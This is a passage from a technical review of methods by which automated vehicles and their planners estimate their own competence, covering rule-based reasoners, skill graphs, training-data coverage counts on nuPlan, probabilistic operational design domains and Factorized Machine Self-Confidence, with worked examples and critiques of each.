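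Other rules rate the risk from each object. The default is medium. An artificial object smaller than 0.4 metres in every dimension is low risk if the classifier is more than 80% certain of its type, and any object is high risk if the chance of a collision exceeds 20%. The thresholds are much lower for people, since a 5% certainty that the object is a vulnerable road user and a 5% chance of collision are together enough for a high rating. The thresholds therefore reflect how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. The planner tends to keep further away from objects with higher ratings.

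Van der Ploeg and colleagues ran 309 simulated variations with perfect sensors. The car hit a cardboard box in one and failed to reach its destination in two. In all 192 variations with a crossing pedestrian, it waited and then finished the route. The researchers attribute the collision to the car detecting oncoming traffic late and turning back towards its own lane. The rule's 50-metre limit leaves little time in any case, since two vehicles approaching each other at 10 and 11 metres per second cover that distance in 2.4 seconds.

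### From doubt about a vehicle to a competence estimate

Those simulations also assumed that the software could predict exactly where other road users would go. Researchers at the same institute, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research (TNO), had earlier built a system to judge when such predictions deserve trust. Comi, Grappiolo and colleagues (2021) present it in *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions*, and Paardekooper, Visser and Pauwels (2020) describe it further in *Meaningful Control of Autonomous Systems*. The system works in six steps:

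1. A neural network takes measurements of a nearby vehicle, such as its speed and acceleration, and predicts whether it will cut in front of the automated car.
2. A density estimate scores how unusual each measurement is compared with the network's training data.
3. A reasoner combines these results with facts about the road, such as entrance lanes and visibility. Its rules attach an importance and a doubt to the entities in the graph.
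4. A weighted average turns these values into a single competence estimate.
5. A linear regression fits a straight line to the latest estimates and extends it two seconds ahead.
6. If the forecast is below a threshold, the system hands control to the driver or a backup safety system.

The density estimate in the second step places a small bell-shaped curve on every training value and adds the curves up. For $n$ training values $x_i$ of one feature,

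$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the curve and $h$ sets its width. The system makes a separate estimate for each feature, so it can miss unusual combinations. A gap of 10 metres is common in slow traffic and a speed of 120 km/h is common on an open motorway. Each would look ordinary by itself even when both occur together.

Importance depends on the risk that something poses to the car. An entrance lane is important because a vehicle may merge from it. Doubt is high for a type of vehicle that was absent from the training data, and another rule raises the uncertainty of an observation when forward visibility is low. If $d_i$ is the doubt about entity $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight based on its importance, a simple version of the average is

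$$\text{competence}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1-d_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the certainty $1-d_i$ is 0.9 for the entrance lane, 0.75 for a truck and 0.1 for an unknown motorcycle. With equal weights, the competence is 0.58. If the motorcycle has three times the weight of each of the others, the competence falls to 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would keep control in the first case and hand it over in the second, although the scene is the same. The rules give importance as a category, such as high or low, so someone has to choose a numerical weight for each category.

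An average also hides a single serious doubt in a lot of familiar traffic. If the motorcycle still counts three times but the other entities are ten familiar cars with a certainty of 0.9 each, the competence is 0.72, even though the motorcycle is no more predictable than before.

The forecast in the fifth step can give the driver an earlier warning. If the last three estimates, half a second apart, were 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58, a straight line through them falls by 0.12 per second and reaches 0.34 two seconds later. The system would hand over control now, even though the current estimate is still above 0.5. But the forecast cannot account for a motorcycle that has not yet come into view, because it uses only past estimates.

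TNO's researchers tested the system on two scenarios in a driving simulator. In the ordinary one, a single vehicle cut in at a safe distance on an otherwise empty road. Some of the measurements were unusual for the network, but the reasoner estimated high competence because the vehicle was far away and visibility was good. Comi and colleagues also describe a use case where using the density score alone would have handed control to the driver, but the reasoner's estimate was higher and the car kept control.

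The other scenario resembled a crash near Bathmen in the Netherlands, in which a car on autopilot hit a truck that was changing lanes to let another truck onto the motorway. In the simulation, two trucks and a motorcycle hid a third truck approaching on the entrance lane. The training data contained no motorcycles, and only two of the measured features were within the range of that data. The reasoner estimated low competence because uncertainty about the motorcycle was high and the entrance lane was highly important.

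Both decisions look sensible, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a coin toss would get both right one time in four. The motorcycle scenario shows little advantage over the density score, which would probably also have raised an alarm because nearly all the features were outside the training range. The two methods do differ in the ordinary scenario, but the reasoner's rating was high partly because the vehicle posed no threat, which is a judgement about risk. The network may have been just as likely to mispredict a distant vehicle as a near one, with less harm if it did. Paardekooper and colleagues don't report how often the network's predictions were wrong, so the result does not show whether errors were more common when the competence rating was low.

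They list the simple average, the straight-line forecast and the fixed threshold as limitations, and suggest that a neural network operating on the graph could replace them. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a later TNO method for finding situations in which the vehicle has had too little training.

### Skill graphs and degraded sensors

A fault in the car itself, such as dirt on a camera, can also make it less competent in ordinary traffic. Engineers use skill graphs to trace the effects of such faults. Each node is an activity, such as staying in a lane or estimating the car's own motion, and arrows lead from each activity to those it depends on. The manoeuvre is at the top, while sensing and control of the steering, brakes and engine are at the bottom.

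*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to an unmanned vehicle that protects road workers on German motorways. The vehicle follows the work crew along the hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h and has to stay at least 0.28 metres from the lane marking on its left, because traffic passes on the other side. Following the hard shoulder depends on sideways control, which depends on estimates of the distance and angle to the marking. Those estimates depend on the sensors. Engineers set a requirement for each activity during design. While the vehicle is driving, software measures how well it meets these requirements and passes the ratings up the graph.

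Suppose the vehicle measures its distance from the marking as 0.45 metres. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true distance is below 0.28 metres is about 1 in 3,000. Dirt that raises the standard deviation to 0.15 metres increases the chance to about 1 in 8. The rating for following the hard shoulder should therefore fall, even if the vehicle has not moved closer to the traffic.

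Nolte and colleagues use weights to combine the lower-level ratings rather than passing them up unchanged. The software records which measurements went into each combined rating, to avoid merging ratings that rest on related measurements. Their paper describes the choice of measurements and how to combine them as open research problems, and it does not test whether low ratings precede failures. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which uses the name "capability graphs", points out that the required level of performance varies with the scenario.

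Experts usually draw skill graphs by hand and sometimes forget a skill or a dependency. Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021), in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, automated most of the work with an ontology that links road features to the skills they require. Experts still draw a basic graph for each behaviour. A user then selects a behaviour and the features present in the operational design domain, and the program adds the skills those features require and every skill those depend on, directly or indirectly.

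For lane keeping, the basic graph includes the skills of perceiving the course of the lane and controlling the car's sideways motion. If the user selects solid and dashed lane markings, the program adds a skill for perceiving each type, and both depend on the more general skill of perceiving lane markings. The graph also includes alternative ways to work out the course of the lane, either from camera images or from a digital map and the car's position, so a dirty camera need not reduce the car's lane-keeping rating if the map and position estimate are good enough.

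Experts who checked the generated graphs found no missing skills or dependencies. Jatzkowski and colleagues also compared some of them with hand-drawn graphs and found inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, in rare cases, missing skills in the hand-drawn ones. This is evidence that the program applies the ontology consistently, but not that the ontology is complete. For simplicity, the researchers had left out roadworks and other temporary changes to the road. A car with a graph built from that ontology could therefore get a good rating for every skill and still have no skill for recognising a construction closure like those that Waymo's cars entered.

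The program also left out weather because rain may reduce the quality of a skill but does not create the need for a new one. That is reasonable when listing skills, but a monitor on the road would have to measure the rain's effect. The generated graphs are also too detailed for monitoring, with a separate skill for perceiving each type of traffic sign. Three years later, *How to Drive* (2024) found that no available ability graph covered everything a vehicle needs to drive safely on public roads.

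The same reasoning can help decide whether to begin a task. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026), rules infer an underwater vehicle's capabilities from its components. A language model then retrieves these capabilities and those the mission requires, and assesses whether the mission is feasible. The model therefore doesn't have to work out what each component can do. But a list of components doesn't show how well they will work in murky water or a strong current.

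### Working out who endangers whom

Rules can also identify dangers in the scene itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV built a driving-risk knowledge graph in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026). Its main relation records that one road user poses a risk to another. The direction matters because a car that brakes sharply may endanger the one behind it without being in danger from it.

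The ontology has five parts, covering the road and its users, the order of events in time, movements, unexpected events with their causes, and risks. The researchers wrote 177 rules based on a catalogue of dangerous driving scenarios, and six experts reviewed both the rules and the ontology. Thirty-nine of the rules specify when one road user endangers another, and they cover 27 types of risk, including cut-ins, right-of-way conflicts and hidden road users. The other rules derive intermediate facts that these 39 depend on.

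The reasoner starts with the set of facts from perception, $F_0$. It adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all met, then checks the rules again with the larger set:

$$F_{k+1}=F_k\;\cup\;\{\text{conclusions of all rules whose conditions hold in } F_k\}$$

The reasoner stops when a round adds nothing new. In one test scene, a vehicle ahead and to the right of the automated car brakes suddenly while a pedestrian, hidden from the automated car, crosses in front of that vehicle. The reasoner identifies the braking, finds no visible cause and classifies the event as unexpected. It then infers that there may be a hidden cause and that this endangers the automated car.

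The system turns such conclusions into text for a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs a driving decision. A second model plans the exact path. In the scene with the hidden pedestrian, the vision-language model's decision was to brake hard. When it received rules from a text search instead of the system's conclusions, including a rule about a pedestrian lying in the road, its decision was to brake gently.

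Many systems use this kind of search, which finds rules on a similar topic but does not check whether their conditions are met. The search that found the most risk rules returned 16 rules per scene. It found 66% of the risk rules that applied, but only 8% of the rules it returned applied. The reasoner scores 100% on both measures, but Liu and colleagues point out that this is guaranteed because they used the reasoner's own conclusions as the correct answers.

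The effect on driving is a better test. For 387 scenes, Liu and colleagues kept the camera images and both models the same and changed only the risk information. They scored each plan with

$$\text{score}=s_{\text{collision}}\;s_{\text{road}}\,\bigl(0.3\,s_{\text{progress}}+0.2\,s_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,s_{\text{human-like}}\bigr)$$

where each part is between 0 and 1. The first part is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault and the second is for staying on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. The averages, out of 100, were:

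| Risk information given to the model | Collision avoidance | Human-likeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Rules from the best text search | 87.5 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Text of the rules that applied | 89.1 | 60.7 | 62.7 |
| Conclusions about the scene | 89.2 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| Conclusions and rule text | 90.3 | 60.2 | 64.2 |

The reasoner's full output improved collision avoidance by 2.8 points over the best text search, or about 11 of the 387 scenes. The planned paths became slightly less like those of human drivers. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

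These results show that information about dangers in a scene can lead to safer plans. However, the graph contains no estimate of the planner's competence, so the results do not show whether the system can predict when its own plan will fail. A simple test of this would be to compare collision rates in scenes where the reasoner found a risk with those in scenes where it found none.

### Dependence on perception and on complete rules

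Rules are most useful for dangers that are rare but easy to describe. An expert can write down that sudden braking without a visible cause may mean a hidden pedestrian, while a neural network would probably need many examples to learn the same connection. People can also read the reasons for a rule-based decision. If a car hands over control because of a motorcycle near an entrance lane, an engineer can check whether the motorcycle was there and whether the rule makes sense.

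But the reasoner works only with the facts it receives. If the perception software labels the motorcycle as a car, the rule about unknown vehicles does not apply and the doubt stays low. The competence estimate will then be too high in the kind of situation the rule was meant to catch.

Rules with many conditions are especially sensitive to such errors. The 39 risk rules of Liu and colleagues average about 10 conditions each, and some have 20. If perception gets each condition right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all 10 will be right 82% of the time and all 20 only 67% of the time. In practice the errors are often related, because several conditions may concern the same object, so the real figures could be higher. Errors can also make a rule apply when it should not, which causes a false alarm.

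Even with perfect perception, the reasoner can find only the dangers that its rules describe. It reports no risk both when a scene is safe and when its rules don't cover the danger. A distance score may react to an object that nobody thought of, which is a good reason to combine the two methods, as TNO did. But TNO's reasoner also let the rules override an alarm from the density score, which helps when the alarm is false but is dangerous when the rules have missed something.

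Adding more rules reduces the gaps but takes expert work. The 2025 survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* lists extensive manual engineering and difficulty scaling as the main limitations of ontology-based methods. New rules can also conflict with old ones. For example, anyone adding a roadworks rule to van der Ploeg and colleagues' table has to decide whether it should outrank the rule about oncoming traffic.

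Designers can also write rules about the limits of perception, as TNO did when it raised the uncertainty of observations in low visibility. A similar rule could raise the uncertainty when two sensors disagree about what an object is. This would catch some mislabelled motorcycles, but not one that both sensors identify as a car.

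## Knowledge graphs that count what the training data covered

TNO's 2021 reasoner relied on experts to specify which vehicles and roads should lower confidence. Braat and colleagues, also at TNO, replaced much of that judgement with counting. For each moment of a drive, their program counts the training scenes with the same combination of road features and nearby traffic. The competence estimate is low if there are few such scenes or if the current scene is complicated. They also compared the estimates with a planner's errors, which the earlier TNO work did not do.

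### From a moment of driving to a count

The scenes come from nuPlan, a dataset of human driving. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), it covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Braat and colleagues used Boston and Singapore, and turned every half second of driving into a graph in three steps:

1. The program selects the lanes, intersections and pedestrian crossings whose centres are within 50 metres of the car.
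2. It cuts the lanes into segments of at most 10 metres. It links each segment to the next one and, through the lane markings, to those beside it.
3. It attaches the car, other road users and objects such as traffic cones to the lane segments they overlap most, and records their type, speed and size.

This produced 179,144 graphs for Singapore and 72,480 for Boston, or about 25 and 10 hours of driving. nuPlan has around 120 hours for each city, so the counts accurately describe a planner's training data only if the planner was trained on the same portion of nuPlan. The graphs contain no traffic lights, stop lines or road signs.

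The program then searches each graph for nine patterns. The pattern for a straight road, for example, is two lane segments in a row. The searches found these numbers of matches:

| Pattern | Singapore | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a straight road | 116,838 | 50,826 |
| Car approaches an intersection | 108,818 | 47,256 |
| Car crosses an intersection | 114,956 | 44,614 |
| Vehicle behind the car | 32,714 | 32,568 |
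| Vehicle ahead of the car | 19,539 | 24,571 |
| Car approaches a pedestrian crossing | 5,149 | 11,173 |
| Car enters a roundabout | 130 | 104 |
| Car leaves a roundabout | 91 | 65 |
| Car is on a roundabout | 287 | 50 |

A scene can match several patterns, and the program counts each combination separately, so a car approaching an intersection behind another vehicle is in a different group from one approaching with no vehicle ahead. About 34% of the Boston scenes have a vehicle ahead, but only 11% of the Singapore ones do, so a planner trained in Singapore has relatively few examples of following other vehicles to learn from.

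### The competence formula

Let $c$ be the number of training scenes with the same combination of patterns as the current scene, and $n$ the number that developers consider enough. Then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\min(n,\,c)}{n}$$

If the combination occurs 1,500 times and developers require 2,000, the coverage is 0.75. Any combination that occurs at least 2,000 times has a coverage of 1. Braat and colleagues set $n$ to the average count per combination, which was more than 2,000 in Singapore and less than 1,000 in Boston.

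Complexity is the average of three parts:

- The first is the number of different kinds of thing in the scene, such as lanes, crossings, pedestrians and cones.
- The second is the number of obstacles, which means cones, barriers and other generic objects.
- The third depends on moving traffic. It increases with the car's own speed and with the number, closeness and type of the other road users.

Before scaling, the third part is

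$$c_3'=v\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tfrac12\left(e^{-|x_j|}+e^{-|z_j|}\right)\ln\!\left(1+e^{a_j}\right)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $x_j$ and $z_j$ are the distances to road user $j$ along and across the road, and $a_j$ is a fixed difficulty rating for that type of road user. The program rescales each part so that the lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

The competence estimate combines the two quantities:

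$$\text{Competence}=\text{Coverage}\times(1-\text{Complexity})$$

With a coverage of 0.75 and a complexity of 0.30, competence is 0.75 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.525. This does not mean that the planner has a 52.5% chance of success. A scene with full coverage and a complexity of 0.475 gets the same estimate, but the method does not ensure that the planner fails equally often in both scenes.

The complexity measure simplifies one from *Complexity Quantification of Driving Scenarios with Dynamic Evolution Characteristics* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has three parts. The first part covers weather, light and time of day, and the second includes slippery roads. TNO's graphs lack this information, so a wet night and a dry afternoon get the same competence estimate if the road and traffic are the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues also multiply the third part by the sum of the other two instead of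 averaging all three, as TNO does. They checked their measure against the performance of object-detection software, which does a different task from path planning.

The traffic formula gives some odd results. Its value is 0 whenever the car is stationary, even in a crowd. If the distances are in metres, a vehicle 40 metres straight ahead contributes 0.5 before the adjustments for speed and type, because its sideways distance is 0. A pedestrian 3 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side contributes only 0.05. Even with the original measure's type ratings, which run from 0 to 1, the distant vehicle counts at least five times as much as the pedestrian.

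### A planner trained in Singapore and tested in Boston

Braat and colleagues trained a neural network on Singapore data to predict the car's path, and tested it on Boston scenes. They calculated coverage from the Singapore counts alone. For each test scene, they compared the network's path with the one the human driver had taken, using four error measures. If the competence estimate works, errors should be smaller where competence is higher, so the correlations should be negative:

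| Error measure | Correlation with competence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (path ends more than 2 m from the driver's) | −0.103 | 0.0012 |
| Average distance between the paths | −0.092 | 0.0035 |
| Distance between the end points | −0.087 | 0.0059 |
| Distance between the end points, adjusted for the network's confidence | −0.090 | 0.0046 |

All four correlations are in the expected direction. A weak link between competence and error probably exists, judging by the p-values, which are the chances of getting correlations at least this strong if the two were unrelated. Squaring the correlations shows that competence accounts for only about 1% of the variation in each error measure.

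The correlations and p-values together suggest that the test used roughly 1,000 scenes. This estimate comes from the standard formula, which assumes that the scenes were independent. With 1,000 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the strongest correlation runs from about −0.16 to −0.04. If many of the scenes came from the same few drives, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Converting the correlation to AUROC makes it easier to compare with other methods' results. If competence followed a bell curve with the same spread among hits and misses, a correlation of −0.103 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57 at a miss rate of 20%, and about 0.56 at 50%. Both values are not much better than guessing and are close to the 0.58 for Zhu and colleagues' familiarity alarm.

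Braat and colleagues sorted the scenes into five bands by competence. The average miss rate rose from the lowest band (0 to 0.2) to the middle one (0.4 to 0.6), then fell. An operator who refused to drive in the lowest band would therefore have avoided scenes with a lower average miss rate than those in the middle band.

The limits on complexity suggest that the coverage part of the formula failed here. The highest complexity in the data was about 0.55, so competence below 0.2 requires coverage below about 0.44, while competence between 0.4 and 0.6 requires coverage of at least 0.4. The network missed less often on scenes in the lowest band than in the middle band, even though nearly all of the lowest-band scenes had fewer training examples. Some of this could be chance, since 1,000 scenes would leave only about 200 per band on average.

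The error measures may explain some of it. A path that passes an obstacle on the other side from the human driver's can be safe and still count as a miss. Misses are also more likely at higher speeds. At 10 metres per second, misjudging the car's speed by 5% puts its predicted position off by 2.5 metres after five seconds, while a car waiting in a queue is easy to predict.

### Why the link is so weak

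Braat and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a planner can succeed in a scene it has hardly seen before. In one of their examples, the estimated competence was low, but the network correctly predicted that the car would stay still behind the vehicle ahead. This explanation is plausible, and familiarity scores have the same problem. But it is also a reason not to use the count as a competence estimate, because a useful estimate would separate easy unfamiliar scenes from hard ones.

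Their second explanation is that the graph or the nine patterns omit something that affects performance. A study of another planner in the same two cities, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), supports this. When trained in Singapore, the planner reached its goal in 55.5% of simulated nine-second scenarios there but only 36.7% of those in Boston.

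Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, but when Wang and colleagues mirrored the Boston maps, the success rate rose only to 38.2%. They attribute the rest of the gap to differences such as lane width, intersection layout and traffic density. None of the nine patterns records these or which side traffic drives on, so a straight road in Boston gets the same coverage as one in Singapore, even if the planner is much worse at driving on it.

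More detailed patterns could capture some of these differences, and Braat and colleagues plan to add them. But every new pattern splits the training scenes into smaller groups. Nine patterns allow up to 511 combinations, while 19 would allow more than 500,000. Many of those combinations could never occur, but the remaining groups would still be smaller, and many would contain too few scenes for the count to be informative.

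The measure also bases the required number $n$ on average counts, not on how many examples a planner needs. If a company collected ten times as much data with the same mix of scenes and set $n$ in the same way, both $c$ and $n$ would grow tenfold and every coverage value would stay the same. A better approach would be to train the planner on increasing amounts of data and set $n$ at the point where failures in a given kind of scene stop falling.

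The count also includes every half second as a separate example. A car that waits for a minute at an intersection adds 120 scenes, although it has met the situation only once. The 508 roundabout scenes in the Singapore data amount to just over four minutes of driving.

Multiplying coverage by one minus complexity is an assumption too. Braat and colleagues reason that complex scenes need more training examples, but $n$ is the same for simple and complex scenes. A scene with a complexity of 0.5 can't have a competence above 0.5, even with a million examples. They acknowledge the extreme case, in which a complexity of 1 gives a competence of 0. Requiring 4,000 examples instead of 2,000 when complexity is 0.5 would fit their reasoning better. Developers could also use recorded failures to decide how much weight to give each part.

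Each graph represents a single moment, so it can't show that a vehicle is cutting in. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes graphs that can join several moments, so that a cut-in appears as a vehicle changing from "neighbour" to "leading vehicle".

Some scenes, including one in which the car seems to be in a car park, match none of the nine patterns. They make up about 3% of the Singapore scenes (5,457) and 2% of the Boston scenes (1,618). The coverage formula applies only to scenes with at least one pattern, so a monitor would need a separate rule for the rest. Giving them a coverage of 0 would be cautious. Treating "no match" as one more combination would give it full coverage, because the Singapore count of 5,457 is well above the average count.

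Roadworks cause a related problem because they have no pattern of their own, so a closed road with rows of cones can match the same common patterns as an open one. The cones increase the complexity, but mainly through one of its three parts. At full coverage, with the other two parts at 0.3 and 0.1, going from no cones to the highest number in the dataset reduces competence from 0.87 to 0.53. Whether that is low enough to stop the car depends on a threshold that nobody has tested against failures.

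A deeper limitation is that the measure contains no information about the planner. Two networks trained on the same data get the same competence estimates, even if one learned well and the other badly. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared information about the planner with information about the scene, using three planners that turn images from six cameras into a path. They hid parts of the images to find which parts each planner relied on, then measured how concentrated that reliance was. They also calculated simple facts about the scene, such as the number of visible objects.

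Scene facts alone predicted collisions on the planned path with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64, depending on the planner. The measures of reliance reached about 0.77 for all three planners, and adding the scene facts raised this to between 0.77 and 0.80. Yang and colleagues did not test coverage, so it might add more than their scene facts did. Their method also has to run the planner many times for each scene, whereas a count-based competence estimate needs only a search of the current graph and a stored table.

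Counting also requires no change to the planner, and engineers can read the result. They can count before training too, when a low count for roundabouts is a good reason to record more of them. The evidence for this use is stronger than the evidence for using the count on the road to predict whether the planner will fail.

### Coverage of an operational design domain

The coverage formula comes from this kind of data planning. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how completely a dataset includes the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in a system's operational design domain. Engineers can't list every possible drive, so they divide the domain into categories and count the examples in each.

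De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, do this with scenario categories, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". If $N(L,C)$ is the number of recorded scenarios in category $C$ with tag $L$, and there are $|\mathcal C|$ categories and $|\mathcal L|$ tags, then

$$\text{Coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal L|\,|\mathcal C|}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\bigl(n,\,N(L,C)\bigr)$$

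The cap at $n$ prevents thousands of ordinary scenarios from making up for a missing kind of scenario. Braat and colleagues applied the same cap to one combination at a time.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the formula on more than 200,000 scenarios from drone videos of German motorways, with 10 categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% when they required 10 examples of each pairing, but lower when they required 100. For example, only 12 recordings showed the car changing lanes in front of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moved to the right, so that pairing scores 1 at $n=10$ and 0.12 at $n=100$. They don't settle how many examples would be enough.

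A score of 100% also depends on the chosen categories and tags. The 18 tags describe vehicles and their movements, so data with full coverage in this test may not include any rain. De Gelder and colleagues also measure the share of moments in the data that belong to at least one category, and point out that two broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would bring this share to 100%.

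Coverage can still reveal useful gaps. Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 typical arrangements of vehicles and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes and 2,050 simulated ones. An arrangement in which a vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, so a developer who relied on that simulator would hardly have tested that situation. But the 18 arrangements accounted for only 62% of the road users in the two datasets. Mühlenstädt and Bause suggest calculating how often an automated vehicle fails in each arrangement, which would link coverage to competence, but they did not do so.

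Even complete coverage of the operational design domain may not be enough. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the system has to cope with whatever it encounters, and they leave it to future research to measure how much of that the domain includes.

### Adding probabilities to the ontology

Requiring the same number of examples for every combination ignores how common each one is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding probabilities to an ontology that divides all possible situations into classes. Each class's probability is how often it is expected to occur where the system will work.

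Wiesbrock shows why this matters with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. In general, if class $k$ has probability $P_k$ and the system fails in a share $f_k$ of its cases, the overall failure rate is

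$$F=\sum_k P_k f_k$$

For the cats and dogs, this is 4/7 × 5% + 3/7 × 15%, or 9.3%. Developers can use the same formula to reweight old test results for a new area, as long as the tests included every class that occurs there.

Finding the probabilities is the hard part, because a realistic domain has far too many combinations to list. Wiesbrock's modellers specify how common each feature is on its own and describe in simple terms how features depend on each other. In a railway example, they give the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, and state that faster lines tend to have gentler curves. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for the combinations. The modellers can use these to draw random test cases that include the track, signals, weather and crossing traffic.

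Such a model would improve on TNO's count, which uses the same fixed $n$ however common a type of scene is. Roundabout scenes make up 508 of the 179,144 scenes in the Singapore data, or 0.28%. If the model estimated that they make up 1% of driving in the intended area, the data should include about 1,800 of them, and 508 would be a clear shortfall. If the estimate were 0.1%, 508 would be more than their share.

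But a proportional share is not always enough, because a planner also needs to handle rare events well, such as a child running into the road. Wiesbrock makes a similar point about detecting people on railway tracks. A system that misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million can roughly meet an average limit of one miss in 100 million, yet exceed that limit for people with dark skin. The remedy is to set the limit for each group and use the model to draw enough test cases from each one.

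The proposal also calls for splitting each class of situations until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within it. Each class's failure rate could then serve directly as a competence estimate. TNO's patterns have not been shown to meet this condition, and the drop in success between Singapore and Boston suggests that some would not. Wiesbrock concedes that finding such a division systematically is hardly possible in practice, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

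Measuring the failure rates also takes many tests. For an observed failure rate $\hat f$ and an acceptable error of $d$ in either direction, the number of test cases at 95% confidence is about

$$N\ge\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2\hat f$$

Measuring a failure rate of 0.5% to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 3,100 randomly chosen cases. If both the failure rate and the acceptable error are 100 times smaller, it takes about 307,000. Developers who want a reliable estimate for each class need this many cases per class, so Wiesbrock recommends generating many of them in simulation.

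The method has had little testing so far. In a research project on automated trains, a rudimentary version supplied test cases for an object detection system. Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments in which even rough probability models gave better test results than choosing combinations evenly. Those experiments concern a system's overall accuracy and don't show that the model can predict which situations will make the system fail. The 2026 report contains no comparison with actual failures. It proposes a detailed trial on a specific AI system as the next step, followed by a comparison with conventional methods.

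## Forecasting success by simulating the task

Unlike TNO's count of training scenes, a simulation can account for how good the planner is. The software runs the planner many times on a model of the task and compares the results with the evaluator's standard. Israelsen and colleagues assess their doughnut truck this way. They call their framework Factorized Machine Self-Confidence because it divides confidence into several factors.

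### The truck's task as a Markov decision process

Israelsen and colleagues describe the truck's trip past the motorcycle gang as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- **States** are the possible situations. Here a state is the position of the truck together with the position of the gang.
- **Actions** are the choices available in a state, such as turning left, going back or staying put.
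- **Transition chances** give the probability of each next state after an action. In some of the tests, the truck has a 70% chance of reaching the intersection it chose and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.
- **Rewards** are numbers that express what the designers want. The truck gets −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it and +1,000 if it arrives.

"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

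$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its value.

The solver is the software that searches for a policy. A map with 13 intersections has 169 combinations of truck and gang positions, and one with 45 has 2,025. A second gang would raise the larger map's total to more than 91,000. Exact solvers soon become too slow as the number of combinations grows, so the truck uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates moves up to a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action with the best estimated result.

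### Five factors

A plan can fail because the task is hard, the solver is poor or the model is wrong. The framework therefore has a separate factor for each possible weakness:

| Factor | Question | What could lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Will the results meet the evaluator's standard? | An extra stop far from the destination |
| Solver quality | Is the solver good enough for this problem? | Time for fewer simulated moves |
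| Model quality | Does the model match the real world? | A coarser division of roads and time |
| Match with the user's intent | Do the rewards express what the user wants? | An instruction that is hard to turn into rewards |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Bad results on the same roads |

The paper fully implements only the first two. The others are harder to compute before a task. For example, a truck could test its model against logs of earlier trips, but it has none on its first trip through a new road network.

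### The outcome score

The evaluator chooses an outcome $z$, such as the total undiscounted reward of a trip, and the lowest acceptable value, $z^*$. The software then simulates many trips under the truck's policy and estimates the distribution of outcomes, $f(z)$. From this it computes two margins:

$$U=\int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)\,f(z)\,dz,\qquad L=\int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)\,f(z)\,dz$$

$U$ is the average amount by which trips exceed the standard, with trips below it counting as zero. $L$ is the average shortfall, with trips above the standard counting as zero. The last step turns their ratio into a score between −1 and 1:

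$$I_O=\frac{2}{1+e^{-k\ln(U/L)}}-1=\frac{U^k-L^k}{U^k+L^k}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steeply the score changes when the margins are nearly equal, and the examples below use $k=1$.

Suppose a trip returns 10 with a chance of 0.6, 2 with a chance of 0.3 and −20 with a chance of 0.1, and the standard is 0. The upper margin is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6 and the lower margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0. The score is (6.6 − 2.0)/(6.6 + 2.0), or 0.53, although the trip has a 90% chance of success. In one of the paper's own examples, the return is equally likely to be 25 or −5. The score is higher, at 0.67, although the chance of success is only 50%.

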